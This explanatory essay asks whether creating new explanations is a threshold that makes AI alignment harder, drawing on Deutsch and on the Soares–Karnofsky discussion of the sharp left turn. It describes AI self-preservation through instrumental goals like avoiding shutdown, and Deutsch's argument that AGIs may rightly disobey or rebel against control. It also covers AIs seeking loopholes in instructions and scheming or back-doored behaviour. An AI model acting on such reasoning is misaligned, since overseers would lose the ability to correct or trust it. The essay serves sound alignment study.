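# Is the ability to generate new explanations a threshold for harder alignment?

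## What a new explanation is, and what a threshold would mean

AI alignment is the work of giving an AI system the goals and behavior that its developers and users intend. Researchers disagree about whether this will get steadily harder as AI improves, or whether today's methods will fail once AI gains some particular ability. One candidate is the ability to generate new explanations, meaning accounts of why something is so that nobody has given before. Newton's theory of gravity was a new explanation when he published it in 1687, as was Darwin's theory of natural selection in 1859. The dispute is about AI systems that could have come up with theories like these, not systems that have only learned them.

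Some thinkers hold that a system able to generate new explanations would be a different kind of agent from any trained so far, and that its makers could no longer correct it in the usual ways. Others think that explaining improves by small steps, like most skills, or that a machine could explain the world without wanting anything in it. Following the argument requires distinguishing explanations from predictions and proofs, and the motion of the planets provides examples of all three.

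### Kepler, Newton and Bode

In 1619 the astronomer Johannes Kepler published a rule that connects a planet's distance from the Sun with its period, the time it takes to orbit. If r is the distance in astronomical units (one unit is the Earth's average distance from the Sun) and T is the period in years, then T² = r³. Mars is 1.524 units from the Sun and takes 1.881 years to orbit, and both 1.524³ and 1.881² are about 3.54. For Jupiter, both numbers are about 141. Anyone with the rule can predict a planet's period from its distance.

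Kepler found his third law by trying patterns against data. His earlier idea, that the five regular solids fit between the planets' spheres, missed the observations by about 10 per cent. In *Terence Tao*, an interview published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the mathematician compares the successful attempt to regression and thinks Kepler was lucky that six planets were enough to lead him to the right curve. The curve gives no reason why the planets follow it, and Kepler would have written down the fourth power of the distance if the data had favoured it.

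Isaac Newton's theory does give a reason. Suppose that the Sun, of mass M, pulls a planet of mass m with a force GMm/r², where G is a constant of nature, and treat the orbit as a circle. The planet covers the circle at a speed v = 2πr/T. To stay on it, and not fly off in a straight line, it needs an inward acceleration of v²/r, which works out as 4π²r/T². Gravity supplies an acceleration of GM/r², since the planet's own mass cancels. Set the two equal:

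4π²r/T² = GM/r², and therefore T² = (4π²/GM) × r³

This is Kepler's rule, with the constant filled in. (Real orbits are ellipses, so the full algebra is longer, and half the ellipse's long axis replaces r.) The constant depends on the Sun's mass but not on anything about the planet, so the same rule applies to Mercury and Saturn. With Jupiter's mass in place of the Sun's, the formula also applies to Jupiter's moons.

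It also covers the Earth's Moon and a falling apple. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii from the Earth's centre, so the Earth's gravity there should be 60², or 3,600, times weaker than the 9.8 metres per second squared at the ground, which is about 0.0027. Calculating the Moon's inward acceleration separately, from its distance and its 27.3-day orbit using 4π²r/T², gives the same figure. Tides follow from the same law. The Moon pulls the ocean on the near side of the Earth slightly harder than it pulls the Earth's centre, and the centre slightly harder than the ocean on the far side, so the water bulges on both sides and most coasts get two high tides a day. When the Sun lines up with the Moon, their effects add and high tides are higher.

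The history was messier than Newton deducing a law that Kepler had supplied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*. Newton knew of seven ways of calculating orbits, all about equally accurate, and few astronomers took Kepler's distance rule seriously. The idea of an inverse-square force first came from combining that rule with the mathematics of circular motion. The algebra above also works in this direction, since assuming T² = r³ gives a force that weakens as 1/r².

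Both directions are valid proofs, but only one explains anything, because the timing of the planets' orbits does not make the Sun pull as it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* includes a more everyday example. Given the angle of the Sun, one can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow, but the shadow is not why the pole is that tall. This difference matters for AI because a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a programming language such as Lean, but there is no such routine for checking whether an account gives the real reason for something.

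A rule can also predict something without explaining it, and Bode's rule is the standard example. Johann Titius stated it in 1766, and Johann Bode made it known from 1772. The rule starts with the numbers 0, 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on, doubling each time after the 3. Adding 4 to each number and dividing by 10 gives results close to the planets' distances from the Sun.

| Body | Bode's rule | Actual distance (astronomical units) | Discovery |
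|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 | ancient |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 | ancient |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 | – |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 | ancient |
| Ceres | 2.8 | 2.77 | 1801 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 | ancient |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.58 | ancient |
| Uranus | 19.6 | 19.22 | 1781 |
| Neptune | 38.8 | 30.07 | 1846 |

After Bode published his rule, Uranus and Ceres were both found where it predicted, so in 1801 it looked like a law of nature. Neptune was then found nearly nine astronomical units from where the rule predicted, and Tao concludes that the rule was a numerical fluke. But Neptune's discovery was a great success for Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier used the law of gravity to calculate where an unseen planet must be if it was disturbing Uranus's orbit, and astronomers in Berlin used his calculation to find Neptune.

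### What makes an account an explanation

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch (2011) uses a conjuring trick to show that prediction doesn't require an explanation. Someone who has seen many shows can correctly predict every time that the person in the box will reappear unharmed, without any idea how the trick works. Deutsch argues that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that one cannot change its parts without ruining the explanation. The Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Demeter misses her daughter fails this test, because a different god or a different quarrel would explain winter just as well. In the true explanation, the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for half the year, and every detail is needed to account for the seasons.

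Newton's law does well by this standard. If we change the power of distance from 2 to 2.1, Saturn's year comes out at about 33 Earth years instead of 29.5, and the Moon's acceleration drops from 0.0027 to 0.0018 m/s². Bode's rule does badly, because nothing in it requires the number 2. In 1913 the astronomer Mary Blagg replaced its doubling with a ratio of about 1.73, added a correction, and got a better fit. Still, how hard an explanation is to vary is a matter of judgement. Deutsch gives no measure of it, and two people with different background knowledge may disagree about which changes spoil an explanation.

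Philosophers of science have proposed other accounts of explanation. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argues that science explains by reducing the number of separate facts we have to accept without explanation. Newton's laws of mechanics, for example, accounted for both the planets' orbits and the fall of stones near the ground, which had been independent facts. On this account, Newton's theory is explanatory even though he admitted he didn't know what causes gravity, because an explanation can rest on a strange fact provided that it replaces several brute facts with one. But it is hard to say what counts as one fact, since anyone can join two laws with the word "and" and call the result one law. Friedman answers that laws count separately if there could be separate grounds for accepting them. His definition ran into technical trouble, and the Stanford Encyclopedia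 of Philosophy describes later attempts to repair the idea and objections to them.

A different approach ties explanation to what would happen if someone changed things. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but forcing the needle back up will not prevent the rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) sets out the philosopher James Woodward's account, in which a causal explanation must show how the result would differ if its causes did. For example, we can use Newton's formula, but not Kepler's rule alone, to calculate that a year would last six months if the Sun were four times as massive and the Earth stayed at its present distance.

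All of these accounts put Newton's law above Bode's, so the choice between them matters little for what follows. On all of them, explanations can also be better or worse. One theory can be harder to vary than another, unify more, or hold up under a wider range of changes. (Newton's own law has to be replaced by Einstein's theory where gravity is very strong.) These differences of degree between explanations don't show whether the ability to create them is gained gradually or in a jump.

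Deutsch defines creativity as the capacity to create new explanations. He insists that no procedure derives them from data, so somebody has to guess them and then criticise the guess. Tao believes that AI has already made generating ideas almost effortless and that checking is now in short supply. Checking can be slow even for a theory as good as Copernicus's. The ability at issue therefore includes finding a theory that survives criticism, as well as producing many candidates.

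### Alignment, oversight and agency

Developers pursue alignment largely through training. They train a model on large amounts of text and other data, then adjust it by rewarding behaviour that people or other models rate highly. The system can end up with the goals its developers intended, or it can end up producing whatever earns approval in the situations they tried. These two outcomes may look alike from the outside for a long time.

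That is one reason for oversight, in which people, or tools they trust, check and correct what an AI system does. For example, an engineer reads the system's code before running it, a second model scans its work for signs of sabotage, and the company withdraws a version that misbehaves. These checks work only if the overseer can recognise a bad result and the system isn't trying to defeat them.

New explanations can make the condition about recognising bad results harder to meet. Good explanations have what Deutsch calls reach, meaning they solve problems beyond those they were created to solve. He points out that physicists predicted the first atomic explosion, and the conditions for it, before anyone had seen one. Testing a system in familiar situations shows an overseer how it behaves there. If the system then finds a theory that makes new kinds of action possible, the old tests may not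 cover those actions, and the overseer may not understand the theory well enough to write better tests.

Agency matters for the condition about not defeating the check. Agency means choosing actions, including what to think about next, in order to bring about goals. A program that predicts tomorrow's temperature has very little agency, while a system that spends months looking for a cure for a disease, deciding along the way which experiments to run and which ideas to drop, has much more. Agency worries alignment researchers because of instrumental goals, which are aims useful for almost any final goal, such as gaining resources, keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. The system looking for a cure can't find one if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on even though nobody trained it to value its own survival.

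### Three claims in one question

A threshold, as the word is used in this debate, is a level of ability at which something changes in kind or abruptly, so that methods that worked below it stop working. "In kind" and "abruptly" are separate ideas. Children learn to read over months, yet a reader can do something that a non-reader cannot do at all. The question whether explaining is such a threshold for alignment bundles together three claims, and each of them could be true or false without the others:

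- The discontinuity claim: the ability to create explanations arrives abruptly, or differs in kind from the abilities that came before it.
- The agency claim: the ability brings agency with it.
- The oversight claim: oversight that was adequate before the ability arrives is inadequate afterwards.

The answer to the title question is yes only if the discontinuity claim and the oversight claim both hold, and the change in ability is what makes oversight fail. Oversight could also fail if explaining improves slowly and smoothly, with reviewers following each new system's work a little less well until they cannot follow it at all. If the ability arrives suddenly but in a system with no goals, overseers have to catch mistakes, which may be hard enough, but not deception. A system with both the ability and goals might remain easy to oversee if accepting correction were firmly among those goals.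 Agency is the most often proposed link between the change in ability and the failure of oversight, though not the only possible one.

Deutsch accepts all three claims. He regards anything that can create explanations as a person, or "universal explainer", who would choose their own aims and whom nobody could, or should, simply control. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also accepts them, but because he thinks original research requires a persistent and dangerous kind of goal-seeking. He expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities extend to new domains but its alignment does not. Another argument for the oversight claim is that a new theory can change what an AI's existing goals refer to. This argument assumes that the AI is an agent, and it applies whether the change is sudden or slow. Gradualists reject the discontinuity claim, and many expect oversight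 to have time to adapt. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, rejects the agency claim and wants to build AI that explains the world without pursuing goals in it.

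## Deutsch's view: whatever creates explanations is a person

Deutsch, who helped found the theory of quantum computing, starts his argument with computers and concludes that an AI able to create explanations would be a person, with a person's rights and freedom to disobey. One can accept the early steps of the argument and still reject the conclusion.

### From universal computers to universal explainers

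Unlike a pocket calculator, which can do only the sums its makers built into it, a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch goes further in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, saying that a program on such a computer could imitate any physical object in as much detail as one likes. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a forum discussion of the full essay, quotes his remark that this was only a guess until he proved it in the 1980s.

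A brain is a physical object, so some program could do whatever a brain does. The philosopher John Searle thinks the computer is just the latest metaphor for the brain, which people used to compare to steam engines and telegraphs. Deutsch replies in *The Beginning of Infinity* that a computer, unlike a steam engine, can simulate everything. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a 2025 podcast interview, he argues that a brain must be at least as capable as a universal computer, because people can work through the computer's steps by mental arithmetic. He says a brain can't be more capable, because no model of computation is more powerful. In Patel's *David Deutsch*, another interview, he considers whether love or mathematical insight might need a special piece of brain tissue that some minds lack. He answers that brain tissue works by exchanging electrical and chemical signals with its neighbours, so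 a device that calculated the right signals could replace it.

Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in thinking that all knowledge comes from conjecture and criticism, and he applies this even to imitation. His example in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) is a person who cuts a groove in some wood and gathers dry kindling to put in it. To copy this properly, a learner has to guess what the groove is for. The learner can't get this guess by watching, or by adjusting the probabilities of guesses they already have. Deutsch concludes that anything that thinks, human or artificial, must think in fundamentally this way.

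That still leaves open how much a mind that guesses and criticises can come to understand. Deutsch's answer relies on what he calls the jump to universality, in which a gradually improving system suddenly becomes able to do everything of a certain kind. Number systems are one of his examples. The largest ordinary Roman numeral is M, for 1,000, so writing a million takes a thousand Ms. With a new letter for a million, a billion would still take a thousand of those letters. Each extra symbol extends the range, but there is always a highest one. Today's system has only ten symbols, but it can write any whole number because a digit's value depends on its position. A million takes seven digits, and a billion takes ten.

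Universality also requires error correction. *Book Review*, a long summary of Deutsch's book, gives spoken language as an example. Accents differ, but every language builds its words from a limited set of sounds, so listeners can tell which sound the speaker intended, and small errors don't accumulate as people pass a message on. Without error correction, a mind's mistakes would accumulate until it could no longer explain anything useful.

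Deutsch believes that our ancestors made a jump of this kind in their ability to explain and that apes did not. Gradualists see apes as closer to us. A universal explainer can in principle understand anything that can be understood. If humans are universal explainers, an AI could surpass them only in speed and memory, and technology can give people more of both. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that some beings may grasp ideas as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch thinks there are no such ideas.

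Deutsch calls anything that can create explanations a person, whatever it is made of. In the Oxford Martin School essay, he says that judging personhood by carbon content would be racist. He calls a program with this ability an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and doesn't think today's AI is an early version of it. He told Sana's interviewers that language models are useful, but that their direction is "almost the opposite" of AGI. He has a similar view of chess programs. He says every improvement since Alan Turing designed one in 1948 has come from confining the search more tightly to moves likely to win. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also choose the most interesting move instead of the best one, or give up chess and invent another game.

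### Disobedience, upbringing and rights

Deutsch argues that a mind looking for a new explanation has to consider ideas that nobody listed in advance, so a programmer who rules out some ideas may rule out the answer. In his view, goals are ideas too, and a thinker revises them like any others. A program that could never break its makers' rules would therefore lack the ability to create explanations, which is what makes something a person. He jokes that existing programs are TOMs, Totally Obedient Morons, and that researchers who want an AGI are trying to build a DATA, a Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application.

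This argument does not show that a mind will reconsider everything it could reconsider. A physicist can entertain any theory of gravity, however strange, without wondering whether to keep feeding her children. Deutsch is right that nobody can rule out her wondering about it, but people routinely trust each other without a guarantee. An AI whose good values were as stable as hers would be a great success for alignment.

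Deutsch adds that nobody could prove from an AGI's initial state which thoughts it will never have, except by running it. Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print a given symbol, though computer scientists prove useful facts about particular programs. If Deutsch is right about AGI, developers who tested one before release would learn only about the ideas it had had so far.

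Deutsch's objection is moral as well as practical. He says that deliberately making an AGI that can't help playing chess would be as wrong as raising a child without the mental capacity to choose a path in life. In his view, treating AGIs as ordinary programs would amount to slavery and brainwashing. They would be entitled to rebel, and sooner or later some would. He thinks a stream of external rewards and punishments, which is roughly how developers now adjust their models, would be "poison" to an AGI.

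Deutsch recommends something closer to bringing up a child. He thinks people should teach an AGI by arguing with it, about morality as well as facts, and expect to lose some of the arguments. It should have full "human" rights and belong to the same culture as everyone else. He suggests that an AGI would own the computer it runs on and could take a job, with an employee's rights. A court could punish a criminal AGI with fines that reduced its access to hardware. He admits that copying raises problems nobody has solved, such as whether a billion copies of one AGI would each get a vote, and whether deleting one of two identical copies would be murder or a minor assault.

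He expects copying to be rare, because an AGI would have to find a computer for each copy and give it up. He also thinks a clone would add little, since it would compete with the original for the same work. Both points assume that society has already granted AGIs property and the right to refuse. Companies now run many copies of the same model at once because the copies are useful, and they do this without asking the model. An AGI that appeared inside such a company would start out in what Deutsch calls slavery.

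A developer might also try to pass on values to an AI without destroying its ability to question them, as parents do with children. This is a middle course between restricting what the AI can think and leaving its values to chance, and Deutsch could hardly call it brainwashing. The developer would have some influence over what the AI wants at first, but much less over what it wants after years of reflection. Whether that counts as alignment depends on how much the AI's values would change.

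Deutsch's advice for ordinary AI is conventional. In TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview by a Dutch research institute, he says that AI must be obedient, that its risks are like those of any new technology, and that people should supervise it properly and step in when it goes wrong, especially at first. He compares it to the steam locomotive, which killed a Member of Parliament at its first public demonstration. So he would have developers supervise a program closely until it becomes a person, then stop treating it as something to control. This makes it very important to be able to tell when a program has become a person.

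### Altman's test

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a test to Deutsch on 24 September 2025. Altman was in Berlin to collect an award from the publisher Axel Springer. TelecomLive's *'Would that be enough to convince you'* reports that his host asked about his favourite book, Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by connecting Deutsch live from Oxford.

Altman's test concerned quantum gravity, a long-sought theory that would reconcile Einstein's account of gravity with quantum mechanics. He asked whether it would be enough if a future GPT-8 worked out quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so, including which problems it was thinking about and why it decided to work on them. Deutsch agreed that it would. Windows Central, reporting on the exchange, objected that a system could solve this one problem without being good at much else.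 That objection would be fair if the test were only a physics exam, but Deutsch was more interested in the system's story of how it found the theory than in the physics.

His fuller reply appears in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He says that we know people are general intelligences by telling their story, and that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", whereas a language model turns a prompt into an output. This fits his older objection to the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's. In his book, Deutsch asks who created the knowledge in the machine's replies. A joke is evidence of thought if the program came up with it, but not if a programmer put it there.

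But language models are good at producing stories. They were trained on many scientists' accounts of their discoveries, and a model could write a convincing one afterwards whether or not it described what happened. To use Altman's test, an evaluator would want records made during the work that show the false starts and what led the system to drop them.

Deutsch does not seem to have commented publicly on the mathematical results of autumn 2026, which include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but others have argued over the same condition. *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (Frank, 2026) discusses more than 300 results that OpenAI released that autumn. Frank, an astrophysicist, calls them an unqualified achievement and notes that humans gave the machines both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two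 and the death machine* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström describes a colleague's argument that AI can't be creative because no AI has ever posed a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis, and calls it moving the goalposts.

Deutsch has not changed his condition. He wrote in 2019 that an AGI must choose which ideas to consider by its own criteria and objectives. He also can't dismiss the results on the grounds that they are mathematics, because he says in Naval's *Deutsch Files III* that people create mathematical knowledge in the same way as any other, by conjecture. The condition itself is harder to defend. François Arago, a senior astronomer in Paris, urged Le Verrier to work on the orbit of Uranus, and nobody thinks less of the discovery of Neptune because Arago suggested the problem. Someone who solves a problem set by another person still has to find smaller problems along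 the way and decide which are worth pursuing. If a machine does this well, choosing the large problem too would be better evidence of its independence than of its ability to explain.

Deutsch has also described a different sign of AGI. He told Sana's interviewers that the sign would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is and why a particular program would have it, rather than anything in the machine itself. He sees no such theory, and so no sign that AGI is close. Yet he believes that evolution produced explainers without any theory of them. He also considers whether researchers could evolve an AGI from ape-like programs in a virtual world, and objects mainly that success would involve immense suffering. Developers today find programs by training them, and often can't say how the resulting programs work. If evolution could create a person without a theory, Deutsch needs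 some further reason to think that training could not.

### Computing something and understanding it

The step from universal computers to universal explainers is the weakest in the argument, if one reads it as a deduction. Every laptop is a universal computer, but Deutsch doesn't think laptops explain anything. The ability to explain depends on the program, and he says we don't understand the relevant program "even in principle". So we can't infer from the brain's universal hardware that the program it runs is universal too.

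A person can also carry out a computation without understanding it. If a language model needs a trillion multiplications to produce one word, someone with a pencil could do them all in about 32,000 years, at one a second, and still have no idea why the result was that word. Deutsch likes to quote a remark he attributes to Einstein, "my pencil and I are more clever than I". Tools do extend what people can compute, but a pencil doesn't help much with understanding, and an explanation has to make sense to somebody.

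Deutsch has a better argument than the one from hardware. When Patel asked what could show that some interesting problem is insoluble, Deutsch said that his view is a philosophical theory that no experiment could refute. He holds it because he thinks every proposed limit on human understanding is a bad explanation. Someone who says that we will never understand consciousness could say the same about anything else, with as much justification. A real limit would come with an explanation of why it exists, like the proofs that certain mathematical questions are undecidable. This argument reasonably puts the burden of proof on people who believe in limits, but it doesn't establish that there are none, because a limit might exist that we are in no position to explain.

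If Deutsch is right that people can eventually understand any theory an AI comes up with, that would help oversight, because no AI's work would be permanently beyond checking. But overseers have to make approval decisions by a deadline, so how long it takes them to understand the work matters nearly as much as whether they can.

### Differences between people

Patel pressed Deutsch on existing differences between human minds. By Patel's figures, 21 to 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level in a national survey of adult literacy, meaning they couldn't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether these people could have invented the theory of quantum computing, and suggested that if they couldn't, not all humans are universal explainers.

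Deutsch replied that some people have brain damage, but that hardware can't account for a quarter of the population. He said the difference must lie in their software, meaning the ideas and interests they have picked up. A friend of his says he would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he doesn't want it enough to learn it. When Deutsch's relatives were forced to migrate, they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Someone who grew up thinking in terms of pride and fear more than logic would have to learn a whole culture before they could learn quantum computing, but Deutsch thinks they could do it.

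Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, roughly as well as one person's scores on different days. Deutsch answered that correlations are everywhere. He said parents might be unknowingly responding to some trait that identical twins share, and how they treat a child at three or four might affect the child's IQ.

That is possible, but it is a poor explanation by Deutsch's own standard. He doesn't specify the trait, and almost any trait would do, so the explanation is very easy to vary. (He says, fairly, that the rival theory doesn't explain how the hardware has its effect either.) His account of a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping on the handle is also too easy to vary. Patel saw a small conjecture and a test. Deutsch attributed the behaviour to a sophisticated genetic program that works in places where no cat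 has been before, and he pointed out that cats can't tell stories. If genetic programs can produce behaviour that looks this inventive, it is hard to tell from the outside where invention starts.

None of this refutes universality. Deutsch allows that minds differ in speed and memory, so a person who would need two hundred years to learn quantum mechanics is still a universal explainer in principle, even though no one lives that long. But if human brains with nearly the same design can differ as much in practice as Patel's examples suggest, being equal in principle to an AI with far better hardware may not be very reassuring.

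### A mind 1,000 times faster

Suppose an AI thinks exactly as well as a capable person but 1,000 times faster. It does a year's thinking in about 8.8 hours. If its overseers go home at six on Friday evening and return at nine on Monday morning, it will have done a little over seven years' thinking in the 63 hours they were away.

Checking is usually quicker than discovering. If a reviewer needs one hour to check what took 100 hours of thought, and the AI does 1,000 hours of thought every hour, then each hour creates ten hours of checking. Ten reviewers could keep up if they worked around the clock. With ordinary 40-hour weeks, it would take 42 reviewers. They would have to divide up the work, but the most important mistakes may be in how the parts fit together.

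Deutsch calls it a fallacy that AGIs are especially dangerous because they could run on better hardware. He says the same technology will speed up human thought, as technology has since the invention of writing. In his view, an AGI that thinks very fast is one with a fast computer, which a human can have too. But having a fast computer doesn't make a person read or understand 1,000 times faster. Deutsch guesses that language models have made his own writing perhaps twice as fast. To close the rest of the gap, people would need something like the brain add-ons he expects one day, and they would need them by the time the fast AI arrived. Until then, they could have other fast AIs check its work, if they had reason to trust those AIs.

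Deutsch is more convincing when he says that many things don't speed up when thinking does. An astronomer who needs three years of data from a satellite has to wait three years, however fast the hardware is. These delays give overseers time to catch up and a chance to refuse before anything happens. Pure mathematics has no such delays, as he concedes, and much of programming has very few.

So speed alone can defeat oversight that relies on people reading everything, even when the AI is honest and they could follow all of its thoughts. This problem doesn't require a new kind of mind, and it doesn't begin at any particular speed. At ten times human speed, the same reviewer would be busy for one hour in ten.

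### Whether moral criticism leads to good values

If an AI can find mistakes in physics, it can presumably find mistakes in its own goals. Deutsch believes there are objective truths in ethics and that people discover them as they discover scientific ones, by guessing and criticising. One of them, he says, is "Thou shalt not close off the paths for error-correction." On this view, an AI that tried to turn the universe into paperclips, as in a well-known thought experiment, would have to be excellent at every subject except judging whether paperclips were worth making. Deutsch also thinks fixing a creative mind on one aim makes it worse at dealing with the unexpected.

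AI developers have some evidence on this last point. They train models with rewards, and some of those models can now prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for generations. Either this training damages creativity less than Deutsch supposes, or the models aren't creative in his sense. He would presumably say they aren't creative. In that case, a system can be extremely capable without the creativity that he expects to make it criticise its goals.

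Deutsch's own history of humanity counts against any simple link between the ability to explain and good values. He thinks people have been able to create explanations for hundreds of thousands of years. For nearly all of that time, he says, they used this ability for copying their elders, and trained their children so harshly that hardly anyone had a new idea. They could have criticised their morals but didn't, and he calls them "monstrously inhuman" in the content of their thoughts.

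Deutsch would answer that their culture prevented it, and that the Enlightenment produced societies in which criticism is normal. In his view, an AGI that grew up in such a society, free and with full rights, would be no more prone to violence than anyone else. Good values would then depend more on upbringing than on intelligence. But what we know about upbringing comes from human children, who are born needing other people and grow up over many years among adults who are stronger and know more. A mind that does seven years of thinking over a weekend could be past its childhood before anyone had a serious conversation with it.

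Deutsch says there will be AGI criminals, as there are human ones, and that a very creative person who turns to evil can already do enormous harm. He relies on decent people, human and artificial, to outnumber such criminals and to invent protections faster than the criminals can invent weapons. Patel once put this to the economist Tyler Cowen, who replied that they might, but that destroying things takes far fewer resources than building them.

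## Soares's view: original research requires dangerous goal-seeking

Deutsch expects a creative mind to question its own goals, and he trusts criticism to improve them. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also expects an AI that does original research to question its goals, but he thinks this would probably end in disaster. His argument, which doesn't depend on whether the AI is a person, is about what a system has to learn before it can do research that goes beyond its training, and what it probably won't have learned by then.

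The fullest account of the argument is by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who doesn't accept it. In late 2022 he showed Soares drafts of some essays on AI risk, and Soares told him that they left out a key difficulty. The two argued about it at length over Slack. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, 2023) summarises both positions, and Soares reviewed the text and broadly endorsed its account of his own.

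### Where the plan runs out

The two men agree about what would make an AI dangerous. It would have to be powerful enough to overcome humanity if it tried, pursue instrumental goals such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, and be unreliable about avoiding obvious harm, such as releasing a bioweapon.

They also agree that one tempting way of training AI tends to produce all of this. If developers reward a system for impressive results that people couldn't achieve themselves, they reward it for gaining resources and getting past obstacles, because achieving such results requires both. If they also punish the harm they notice, they teach it to avoid harm they would notice, so it behaves well for as long as somebody can catch and stop it.

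Karnofsky thinks gentler training might avoid dangerous goal-seeking and still produce an AI that moves a field forward. Soares sees a deep tension between these aims. Someone who has examined ten neurons in a neural network (the simple units it is made of) can examine a thousand more in the same way, and a model could learn to do this by copying. But once the observations have been collected, the next step in the plan is no more specific than "now think of new insights". The habits that still help at that point are very general, such as understanding the whole problem and why it matters, learning things that will be useful whatever happens next, and finding and dealing with obstacles. Soares argues that these habits are instrumental goals, which serve almost any purpose equally well.

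### Imitating Alice

To test this, Karnofsky chose a training method he considered unusually safe. Developers start with a language model about 1,000 times larger than GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and train it to predict text. Then they use a small amount of reward, perhaps ten rounds, to train it for the single task of acting exactly as a particular alignment researcher, called Alice in the example, would. Like anyone, Alice pursues some instrumental goals, but she doesn't do monstrous things to achieve them. Karnofsky and Soares agree that a fully faithful copy of her should be safe.

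On Soares's account, the model begins with random guesses about Alice and then learns easy facts, such as that she says her favourite colour is blue and that she starts on another neuron when she finishes examining one. After that, it can improve only by predicting what she does in situations that nobody has been in before, such as when she has decoded every neuron in a network and needs to work out how they fit together. Soares thinks one of two things must then happen.

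The model may succeed by acquiring the habits Alice relies on. Training strengthens whichever parts of a network improve its predictions, and parts that identify the purpose of the work or look for obstacles to remove help predict almost everyone. When the model later works beyond existing knowledge, those parts keep operating and serve whatever goals it has ended up with.

Without goal-seeking, the model is harmless but useless as a researcher, because it works without direction. It decodes the first neuron again, or one in an unrelated network, or writes at length about what it has done without getting closer to the next step.

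Karnofsky hopes the model would learn Alice's decency along with her research habits. Soares expects decency to take far more training. One reason is that people pursue instrumental goals constantly, so the training text is full of examples, while true tests of decency are rare. Another is that ordinary good behaviour fits many motives. If Alice secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, she still wouldn't murder strangers for their money, because that would be a bad way to get paperclips.

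Such behaviour reveals little about whether Alice is kind or scheming. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a kind Alice would pass up a chance to rob someone 99.99 per cent of the time, and a scheming Alice 99.9 per cent of the time. Watching her pass up a hundred chances multiplies the odds that she is kind by only (0.9999/0.999)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.09. A model could therefore misrepresent her motives and still predict her behaviour very well.

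The training text also includes diaries, confessions and accounts of what people do when nobody is looking, which should make the two Alices easier to distinguish. Soares grants that Alice's recorded thoughts might rule out that she is secretly scheming. He suggests the model could instead represent her as a muddled person who will become more consistent over time, do some slightly bad philosophy, and conclude that she is selfish at heart and would put a back door in an AI if she could. He calls this example blatant and implausible, and offers it only to show the kind of mistake he means.

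### Reconsidering what one wants

Soares worries most about the habit of reflection. An alignment researcher who commented on the exchange describes spending several weeks trying to show that certain probability distributions must take a specific form, then becoming convinced that they don't. At that point, a researcher should ask why they wanted the result and how else they could achieve that purpose.

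The same move is riskier when an AI applies it to its instructions. Suppose its developers ask it to work out how to make AI systems accept correction, and it discovers that the task is impossible as stated. If it then asks why it wanted to do the task and how else it could get what it wanted, it will tend to look for loopholes. Its goals only approximate what the developers intended, and the loopholes are likely to be where the two differ.

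Soares finds it hard to separate refocusing a research programme from reconsidering the larger goals behind it. A thoughtful person may believe for years that they care about one thing, then realise they only ever cared about another. The AI he imagines develops new concepts and ways of thinking, as human researchers do, without needing to rewrite its own code. Nothing ensures that what it decides it "really" wants will be what its makers want. He adds that developers couldn't simply turn off this kind of rethinking, because it is part of how the AI makes progress beyond its training.

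Karnofsky puts Soares's confidence in this argument at about 85 per cent, and thinks that even someone who had studied the question much more closely might reach only 70. Soares didn't dispute the figure, but noted that his overall pessimism about AI doesn't depend on it, because he sees several separate routes to disaster. His confidence comes from playing both sides of an imaginary game. He proposes a way for the model to go wrong after training, and the opponent names training data that would have corrected the fault. He then proposes a subtler fault, and they continue until one of them has to say something far-fetched. He admits that the moves are all invented and that players may disagree about what is far-fetched.

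One reader played both sides of the game alone. The attacker began by proposing a model that decides to kill the researchers who make AI more capable, so that networks stay easy to interpret. The defender answered that the training text contains many reasons not to do this. A few moves later, the attacker suggested that the model might find some way for those researchers to die without Alice feeling responsible. The defender imagined a biology company so opaque that its well-meaning staff would somehow build a bioweapon together, but thought this too far removed from Alice's work on neurons. The reader moved slightly towards Karnofsky's view, but suspected that a more expert attacker might have won. An exercise like this can show that a failure is conceivable, but it is weak evidence of how likely the failure is, and 85 per cent seems high for a conclusion that few other people have reproduced.

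### The sharp left turn

This argument is part of a larger story that Soares told in a 2022 essay. He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The company trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game, not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and to give good answers to moral dilemmas. The training works, and the staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes able to master subjects far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, a change Soares calls the sharp left turn.

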